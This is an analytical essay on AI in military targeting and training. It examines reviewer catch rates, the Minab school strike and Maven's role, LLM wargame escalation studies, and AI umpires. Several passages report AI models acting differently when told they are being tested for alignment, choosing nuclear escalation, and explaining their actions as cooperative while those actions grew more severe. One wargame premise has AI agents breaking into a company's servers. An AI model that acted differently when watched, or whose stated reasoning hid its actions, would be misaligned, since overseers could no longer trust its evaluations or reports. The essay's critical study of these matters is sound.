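| Exercise controller | Whether an inject suits what the students are doing now | Whether it contradicts one of several hundred earlier injects | A searchable log of everything already released |

A lawyer who receives an estimate of two civilian deaths can apply the law correctly and still approve an attack that will kill 20 civilians. The intelligence officer who made the estimate may assume that the lawyer's approval covers the estimate too. Four signatures on a target file amount to four checks only if each signer examines something different and knows what the others have not examined.

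Operators have a further handicap in the arrangement that the Air Force calls "human on the loop", because they decide only about what reaches the top of a computer's list. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the computer makes all the recommendations, then sorts and ranks them, and the person makes some final decisions. This differs from the usual meaning of the term, in which the person does not make the decisions.

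When AI plays the enemy, an exercise controller also has to judge whether an unexpected move makes sense. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, favour adaptive AI opponents for young officers but also want trained instructors and continuing evaluation. Instructors can probably judge the move if they have commanded a force like the one the AI is playing, but probably not if they have only read the software's explanation.

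### What happens to unused skills

Reviewers learned to spot bad plans partly by writing plans. If software writes the first drafts for ten years, current reviewers may lose this skill and new reviewers may never learn it.

Medicine offers some evidence that this can happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it to help spot growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and about 22% a few months afterwards.

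This was an observational study, so changes in the patients or the workload may account for part of the drop. Its subjects were also doctors searching a moving image for a suspicious shape. That task is fairly similar to an operator's work at a sensor screen, but much less like writing a corps order, which depends on thinking through a sequence of events. The result is a good reason for armed forces to measure their own staff, but it is little guide to how large the effect would be.

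In the first DASH trial, battle managers ran a combat scenario with only their existing tools to provide a baseline, according to ExecutiveGov. Repeating that phase every year with people who normally use the AI would be an inexpensive way to check whether their unaided performance was slipping. Schools could ask students to plan one exercise by hand, both to check their unaided performance and to give them practice.

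### Five hundred recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a planning tool makes 500 recommendations in a week, and 20 of them (4%) are wrong. A reviewer reads all 500 and catches 12 of the errors (60%). The other 8 go out with human approval.

| Change to the case | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| The software's error rate halves to 2% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
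| It halves, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| The reviewer catches 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| The tool makes 5,000 recommendations | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The third row describes a real danger. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in a medical informatics journal, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right. Better software can therefore improve outcomes less than its test results suggest, although in this example it still improves them.

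The last row optimistically assumes that the reviewer checks ten times as many items equally well. It also excludes the further effect of having less time, as in the Iran campaign.

The case also leaves out good advice that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 480 sound recommendations, that adds 48 mistaken rejections to the 12 correct ones, so four out of five rejections are mistakes. A commander seeing this might well tell the reviewer to approve more, and some of the 12 faulty ones would then get through.

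### Ways to raise the catch rate

Training reviewers on known failures is probably the easiest remedy to introduce. The West Point results are consistent with such training helping, since cadets receive some instruction in AI and followed bad advice less often, but they were not randomly assigned to that instruction. Marine planners who tried a language model called Hermes were taught how it worked and how to question it. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, concluded that catching false output remains a human job. (Tadross worked for the company that supplied the model.) They warned that language models were unreliable at counting and judging distances. That warning was useful in 2023, but a reviewer still watching for bad arithmetic might miss a badly chosen sensor, so the failures covered in training have to be updated as the software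 changes.

A more direct remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. A person who has already identified an aircraft as friendly can compare that judgment with the AI's. Every participant in the two aircraft experiments judged first, so the low error rate among cadets is encouraging, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much judging first helped. Judging an aircraft takes a few seconds, but doing the same for a corps order would mean writing the order, which is the work the software was supposed to save. A reviewer could instead spend five minutes listing what the order must contain before opening the draft. Anyone who had listed "river crossing" would have had a good chance of noticing that it was missing from the draft.

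Showing sources makes some errors much easier to catch, such as McMahan's invented articles, but it does little to reveal omissions because missing text has no citation to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A link to the original intelligence report is therefore safer than a fluent explanation generated by the software to support its own output.

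If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and the 8 errors left in the invented case fall to about 3. But independence is hard to achieve. Suppose that 5 of the 20 errors concern a subject neither reviewer knows, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the other 15. The first still catches 12. The second catches most of the remaining 3 and none of the 5, which leaves between 5 and 6 errors. So the second reviewer should come from a different specialty and should not see the first one's verdict. Adding a second reviewer also doubles the review hours, at a time when commands such as NATO's training centre are looking for smaller staffs.

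Seeded errors are mistakes that supervisors plant to see whether reviewers find them. Airport security already uses this method, with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people check less consistent automation better indirectly supports the idea that seeded errors keep reviewers alert, because they make a tool visibly err from time to time. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the real ones, because obvious ones, such as a tank brigade placed in a lake, would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are.

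Seeding also measures the catch rate, which was assumed in the invented case. If supervisors plant 50 errors and the reviewer finds 30, the best estimate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about 7. An armed force could use the result to decide which products need a second reviewer, and could test the other remedies by checking whether they raise the catch rate. It would have to plant the errors in training or in old cases, because a planted error that a reviewer misses in a live target list endangers people as much as any other error.

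## Whether human checks hold at wartime speed

The 60% error-detection figure assumes that the reviewer has time to read. At African Lion 2026, an exercise that US forces held in Morocco with 30 partner nations, one targeting decision took three minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). Staff in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, used Palantir software. A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

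If the officer's estimate is right, the decision has become 40 to 60 times faster. He did not explain what staff used to do in the hours that were cut. The Army lost nothing if they were waiting for phone calls and copying grid references between systems, but it lost a check if somebody spent twenty minutes comparing the target with a recent photograph. An exercise is a poor way to find out which happened, because a wrong approval in an exercise doesn't kill anyone.

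One soldier there told CBS News that he would never be comfortable handing a computer the decisions he makes as an officer. According to the available accounts, officers in the Iran war kept control of those decisions and still made a terrible mistake.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school's land had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. A Guard naval base was still operating less than 100 yards away.

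Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike differ. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives over 170. The highest figure is 168 children and 14 teachers, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes to Iranian state media. But *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 as the number of civilians killed. Somebody has probably confused the total with the number of children.

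### Official statements, early findings and unnamed sources

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then told Fox News on 14 July he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon has said little except that its investigation continues. Weapons analysts who examined fragments from the site identified a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

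By early March, a preliminary internal review had concluded that the United States was probably responsible. People briefed on its findings told CNN that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Klare's summary of the review adds that the school had been put on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. Other accounts of the early findings do not include that claim. Klare also quotes officials who told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and who blamed "human error in wartime".

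All the more detailed accounts come from anonymous sources. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Three sources spoke to CNN for a July report, which The New Arab relays. In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation spoke to Bloomberg. These officials should know the most, although they said they were limited in what they could share. Motives may also shape the accounts, since people who want to keep the targeting software have a reason to blame the analysts, and people who opposed cuts to review staff have a reason to blame the cuts.

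Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. They said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

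### What the software did

Centcom planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar and intercepted communications, on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven also finds the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a weapon and a direction of attack. Officials told Bloomberg that in earlier conflicts staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

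Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude, but accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Neither cites an official document.

No published account blames a language model for mistaking the school for a base. Albergotti writes that the compound had probably been on a target list that Centcom had built over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Maven may still have helped put the school on the first day's list. Officials told Bloomberg that the site, wrongly classified as a Guard facility, went into Maven with other candidates and came out among the recommended targets for Day 1.

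Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls it. On the evidence so far, AI supported the decisions behind the Minab school strike but did not control them. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said in March that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast. A human presumably made the final decision to strike the school too, and that did not protect the children.

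### The checks that missed the school

Several people or systems had noticed the change at the site, or could have.

| Check | What it found or could have found | Why it did not help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst's remarks in 2019 | Changes to the site | The analyst logged them in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Los Angeles Times |
| A separate surveillance tool | The same changes | Its findings never reached the database | The New Arab |
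| Warnings in the target-development software | Intelligence that was years out of date | Officials passed over them | The New Arab |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | New walls and a separate entrance | Reviewers without old and new photographs side by side had little reason for doubt | Albergotti |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Civilians next to the base | No specialist looked at the site | Los Angeles Times |
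| The internet | The school's website and social media, and a business listing | Nobody added the school to the database | Air Force Times, Albergotti |

The first two rows may describe the same discovery, since the sources do not name the tool or the system.

Targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That would date the images to about 2019, but Amnesty International's analysis dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016, and a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Either the images were older than reported, or they did show the school and nobody recognised it. Newer images would solve the problem of outdated imagery but might not prevent a failure to recognise the school.

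The chain of decisions normally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but most of them would have relied on the same database entry. A lawyer who read "Revolutionary Guard facility" would have had no reason to object. The crew that launches a cruise missile may have only coordinates. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Air Force Times that it was almost certainly an attack on given coordinates. His own firm leaves the final decision to an operator, which helps when the operator can see the target through the drone's camera.

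### Warnings passed over for speed

CNN's three sources said the Pentagon's target-development software had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Officials repeatedly ignored these alerts for "expediency", which the sources said contributed directly to the strike. Analysts could not update all the information before the attacks began. One source said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, adding that "it was obviously old info".

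Bloomberg's sources said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence and relied on it too heavily. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared at an early stage and the people at later stages never saw them. An analyst developing targets might dismiss an alert about a ten-year-old entry, and the entry would then reach a planner's screen without the warning. The planner would assume the entry was sound. That would be automation bias, even though the system had flagged the problem to somebody else. This explanation is a guess, because The New Arab does not name the software that gave the alerts, and it may have been Maven itself.

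If a warning can disappear this way, a simple improvement is to keep it attached to the target until somebody resolves it. Every later reviewer should see when the newest photograph was taken, who dismissed the warning and why.

### A warning or a block

A warning leaves the decision with the person under the most time pressure. An analyst with 80 targets to finish by midnight can close an alert in a second, and nobody will ask about it unless something goes wrong. A block stops the target from going forward until somebody fixes the problem that triggered it or a named superior overrides the block.

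For a fixed target such as a building, a block could work as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. The software compares the date of the newest image of the site with the date of the planned strike.
2. If the image is more than 90 days old, nobody can add the target to a strike list.
3. An analyst can remove the block by obtaining a new image and recording what it shows.
4. If there is no time for that, a superior can override the block. The superior has to enter their name, their reason and how old the image is.
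5. The override stays on the file, and a weekly list of overrides goes to someone outside the command that plans the strikes.

Step 1 uses the date of the image because the date of the last review can mislead. If an officer approved a 2012 photograph in January 2026, the review would be recent but the information would be 14 years old.

Step 4 gives the superior a personal stake in the decision, because overriding a block means accepting responsibility for one particular building rather than approving a list of 1,000 targets. An operator would override Arkin's ethical governor in a similar way, by naming the rule being set aside. The record of the override also helps investigators. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the US department said it was not possible to determine whether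 anybody had used AI.

Blocks fail if there are too many of them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets are blocked because their images are old, and one general handles all the overrides at five minutes each. That takes 25 hours, so the general will either delay the strikes or start approving overrides without reviewing them. The remedy is to clear most blocks with new images and reserve overrides for the few targets that cannot wait. Blocks are better suited to decisions that can usually wait a day, such as whether to strike a naval headquarters that has stood in the same place for 15 years, than to urgent ones, such as how a ship's crew responds to a missile attack.

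A superior can have the same incentive to hurry as the analyst, and at Minab the pressure came from above. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration demanded an overwhelming first assault and that this left less time to finalise targets. A general under such an order might have overridden 300 blocks in an afternoon, which is the reason for step 5. A weekly list would have arrived too late for the first day of this war, but it would have left a record of who decided to accept old information.

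### The argument for more automation

Albergotti instead sees the strike as a case for software checks. People built the target list, missed the changes in the satellite images, and failed to add public information to the database. A closer look at the images or an internet search might have prevented the strike, and software can do both for every target on a list without getting tired.

This is persuasive for this particular error. An ordinary program could compare each set of coordinates with public maps, school websites and business listings, and mark any target with a school or hospital within 200 metres. Another could compare new satellite images with old ones. Albergotti reports that the military already has computer vision for this, but that reviewers would normally request it only after noticing something odd. It would therefore not normally catch changes that reviewers had missed.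 Running it on every fixed target would make more sense.

Palantir seems to agree. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, the school was probably not the only doubtful entry, although no figures are public.

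Automatic checks have their own weaknesses. Public maps of war zones may be wrong or missing, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. Users will soon look for a way to switch off a check that flags half the targets in a crowded city. If some staff trusted Maven to catch stale data before it could do so reliably, more will trust it now, and they may look less carefully for mistakes that the new functions do not cover.

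An Air Force general told Defense One that in 2021 one of the service's experimental targeting AIs was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Current image recognition is presumably much better, but a force should still measure the software's accuracy on the force's own targets before letting it clear anything.

The sensible use of automation is to find reasons to stop a strike. If software wrongly marks a target as doubtful, someone spends a few minutes checking it. Software that can also certify a target as safe to strike would bring back the over-reliance that Bloomberg's sources described. Albergotti's sources also see the danger, including Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Maven project, who warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

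### Fourteen minutes for each target

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, so suppose there were ten review teams. Then

> minutes per target = teams × hours × 60 ÷ targets = 10 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4

This assumes every team works 24 hours a day and handles one target at a time. The first row of the next table repeats this case, and each later row changes one number in it.

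| Invented case | Targets | Teams | Hours | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the war | 1,000 | 10 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Review starts 48 hours ahead | 1,000 | 10 | 48 | 28.8 |
| Nine of the ten teams are gone | 1,000 | 1 | 24 | 1.4 |
| An average day of the campaign | 342 | 10 | 24 | 42 |
| Software picks out 50 doubtful targets | 50 | 10 | 24 | 288 |

The daily average comes from a White House count, reported by Klare, of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Compared with that average, the first day was unusually hard. But planners also had the most time to prepare for it, because the United States chose when to start. Most fixed targets had been on lists for years, and reviewers could have checked them in any quiet month. When someone last checked each target properly therefore matters more than how many minutes it got on the day.

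Fourteen minutes might be enough to compare two good photographs, but not to order a new image, ask a specialist what a painted wall means, and hear back. The force would need 42 teams to give every target an hour on the first day. The option in the last row needs fewer teams, which is the best argument for letting software sort the list first, as long as the software picks the right 50 targets.

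Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within the "cognitive capacities of users". A commander could apply that with the formula above. If a proper review takes an hour and there are ten teams, the force can review 240 targets a day, and the rest must wait or get less scrutiny. Some commanders will accept less scrutiny because a slower first strike gives the enemy time to fire back at friendly troops. They should openly decide which targets get the full hour.

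### Fewer people to check

Since August 2021, when a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, the Pentagon had been building up specialist staff to prevent civilian deaths. The specialists map where civilians live and work, estimate who is present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut headcount across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Air Force Times, citing Politico, dates the cuts to February 2026, the month the war began.

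No member of these teams reviewed the school. Officials attributed this to a lack of staff and a decision not to involve the group in planning and operations. Rehiring the nine people at Centcom would have changed nothing if planners had still left them out. The review was routine but never mandatory, so planners could skip it without breaking a rule. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether the specialists' checks would have raised questions about the site, though mapping nearby civilians seems a fairly good way to find a school with its own website.

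Common Dreams reports that Hegseth has spoken of "stupid rules of engagement" and wants "maximum lethality". Cooper, by contrast, told Congress that Centcom was working to improve its prevention of civilian harm, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject in Tampa with technical experts and some allies. But a symposium is no substitute for reviewing targets, and Centcom has not said whether it will restore the posts.

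Accounts of the inquiry give no comparable figures for legal advisers. Albergotti reports that military lawyers scrutinise Centcom's target list, and he was told that they would have had the site removed if anyone had identified it as a school. A shortage of lawyers was probably not the main problem here, since the database listed the site as military. If Air Force Times is right that Claude drafts the legal justification, a lawyer also starts from a text arguing that the strike is lawful, and would need time to think of reasons it might not be.

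Use of Maven is growing. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making it an official long-term programme and pushing all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September, according to a Reuters report cited by Air Force Times. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns against relying on AI output without human oversight.

### Approval and authentication

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

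Approving a target means deciding whether to strike what its file describes, while authenticating it means establishing that the description is true. Faster software helps with approval because it can show the description, the weapon and the flight path on one screen. It helps much less with authentication when the database doesn't contain the correct information, as happened at Minab. A rule that a human must approve each strike could leave no one responsible for authentication.

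The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and an institute for innovative governance. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing added informed argument about human control but little new evidence of what happened inside Centcom.

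Other members of Congress want rules. One proposal would require some governance of the decision-support systems that the Pentagon used to plan strikes on Iran, according to a Hudson Institute analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would cover software that only recommends, which Directive 3000.09 does not. A useful rule would specify who authenticates a target, how recent the evidence must be and who may waive that requirement.

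### An unreleased report

The Pentagon's investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. A separate intelligence review was behind schedule in July, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

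The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike was still unpublished in mid-October. Advisers to Hegseth had told some Pentagon staff that they meant to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. After the elections, a Russian-language summary of an Atlantic article, dated 22 November, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

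The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also tries to force its release. But the 30 days in the House bill do not start as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would avoid this flaw.

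## Whether errors in training scenarios stay in training

An error in a training scenario can have effects outside training, even if it looks harmless compared with the error behind the Minab strike. Students learn whatever they practise, and exercise documents can end up in systems that handle real operations.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Negative training is practice that makes people worse at the real task. It usually happens because an exercise rewards something that would fail outside it, so the student succeeds, repeats the action and forms a habit. A flawed enemy, map or ROE card can each do this, as in three invented cases:

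- An AI opponent never attacks supply convoys. A staff learns to leave its convoys unguarded and send the escorts to the front, and wins.
- A generated map makes every bridge strong enough for tanks. The staff learns to plan river crossings without engineers.
- An AI-written ROE card reads "disabling fire is permitted" and omits that the operation's commander has kept the authority to approve it. A ship's officer practises ten interceptions and fires each time without asking.

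The error on the card is the worst of these because nothing in the game looks wrong. Somebody may comment that the enemy is timid, and an engineer may question the bridges, but when a trainee fires the unauthorised shot, the simulator accepts it and the smuggler stops.

People write flawed exercises too. Garinet and Murphy argue that scripted enemies and tightly controlled scenarios can reward officers for recognising a pattern, so those who know how an exercise works may learn to beat it rather than a thinking opponent. This is part of their case for AI opponents, which could vary more than scripted ones. Theirs is an argument about education, not a trial, but it means that AI-generated exercises should be compared with ordinary exercises rather than perfect ones.

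A human writer's blind spot affects one school, but a flaw in an AI model that every school uses could affect every class. The flaw would also be easier to correct everywhere once somebody had found it.

No one knows how often AI-written scenarios cause negative training. Hans and colleagues, van Oijen and colleagues, and Corson and Kuemmerlein all describe such scenarios but don't report what the trainees learned. A school could find out by teaching one group with AI-written scenarios and another with human-written ones, then putting both through an exercise designed by people who had seen neither set.

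A Marine Corps tournament could supply some evidence about AI opponents. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that Marines and others will play online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 against an AI made by the company Strategy Robot. The Marine Corps says this opponent adapts its strategy during play. Afterwards, players can ask a language model about the strengths and weaknesses shown in their game data.

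The scores will show who can beat this AI. To learn whether the players have become better commanders, the organisers would need to test them against human opponents before and after playing the AI, because someone who has only learned the AI's quirks would not improve against people. The review tool also needs checking, since a player who is given the wrong reason for a defeat will learn the wrong lesson even when the game itself is sound.

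### AI players that escalate

An enemy can behave strangely even if the scenario contains no mistake, because the language model playing it has tendencies of its own. Rivera and colleagues drew attention to this in a 2024 study, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes. In each run, one model played all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, each scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in scenarios that started neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack.

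All five models escalated early on. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most of the models in rare cases chose violent or nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base, the only model its developer had not fine-tuned on human feedback, escalated most.

Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. The last fault is serious for a trainer, because a class that fights two different armies should notice how they differ.

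Those models are now obsolete, but Payne's own experiment suggests that newer ones can be just as warlike. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
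|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that the models did not choose. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came about this way. Gemini's single case was deliberate. The paper's 95% figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures, not the share in which anyone used a weapon.

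No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. An AI enemy that behaves this way could teach officers that pressure never produces a concession, which would be a poor lesson to take into a real crisis.

### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments found far more restraint. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models in geopolitical scenarios chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though the share that chose a nuclear threat ranged from 8% to 22%.

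Some of the gap comes from counting games in one case and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in

> 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28% of games.

That is still well short of 64%, so something else about the games must have mattered. Each player faced an opponent that kept applying pressure, and the instructions described one side's leader as inclined to take risks. Some scenarios also had deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

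Results from a more abstract game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) support the same conclusion. Four models played several versions of the game, and war broke out every time they were told exactly when it would end. This matters for exercises because most have a known last day. A controller may be able to avoid a last-day war by leaving the end date out of the AI player's instructions.

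Elbaum and Panter showed how much a user can change without any technical skill. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed the temperature, which sets how random the output is, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

| Change | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.01 | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 3.33 | Elbaum and Panter |
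| Model told to think about de-escalation first | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Players know the game lasts ten rounds | Games ending in war | 65% | 100% | *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* |
| Players can communicate | Games ending in war | 65% | 42.5% | *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but they tested one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. If 50 words in a prompt can more than halve the escalation score, whoever writes the prompt largely decides how warlike the enemy is, perhaps without knowing it. The calmest enemy is also not the best one for training, because officers who practise against an opponent that always tries to de-escalate will be unprepared for a more aggressive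 one.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down.

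The models' apparent priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. Chupilkin attributes this mainly to lower weights on success and public support, and he found no clear general increase in the weight on civilian deaths. He does not claim that any model was deceiving him. But if staff tell an AI opponent about the test when they vet it, they may approve one that behaves more aggressively in training than it did in the test.

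These experiments are weak evidence of what an AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they cannot say whether 22% is a high rate of nuclear threats. The dispute matters less for training, because students have to respond to the enemy's simulated nuclear threat whether or not it predicts anything about the real world.

Inconsistency is a more practical problem. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, and in escalation scenarios all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two classes could make identical decisions but face very different enemy moves, which would make it unfair to compare their results. If there is time, an exercise controller could address this by generating several enemy moves and picking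 one.

Long exercises may need more of this supervision than short ones. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that students in US graduate programmes had used in four crisis simulations. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Random picking would match the students about as often as the models did in the second round, since each menu had three to six options.

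The students were not experts, and two groups of students might also disagree with each other. But even as the models' actions became more severe, their explanations stressed stability and cooperation, so a controller who reads only the explanations could miss the change.

### AI umpires

Somebody also has to decide whether each move works. In the 1820s, umpires of the early wargame Kriegsspiel used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Epstein (2026) points out in *Thumb on the scale* that someone must make the same choice for an AI umpire. He calls the umpire's procedure the "adjudication method" and tested how much it matters.

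Epstein used 378 player actions from nine scripted games. The games were about a civilian incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the umpire sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the original rolls and changed only the umpire.

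In one case, a player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the same action fails.

He then had two AI umpires rule on the same actions again.

| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | None |
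| Semi-rigid | The rulebook, but the AI may adjust it | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Free | The AI alone | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

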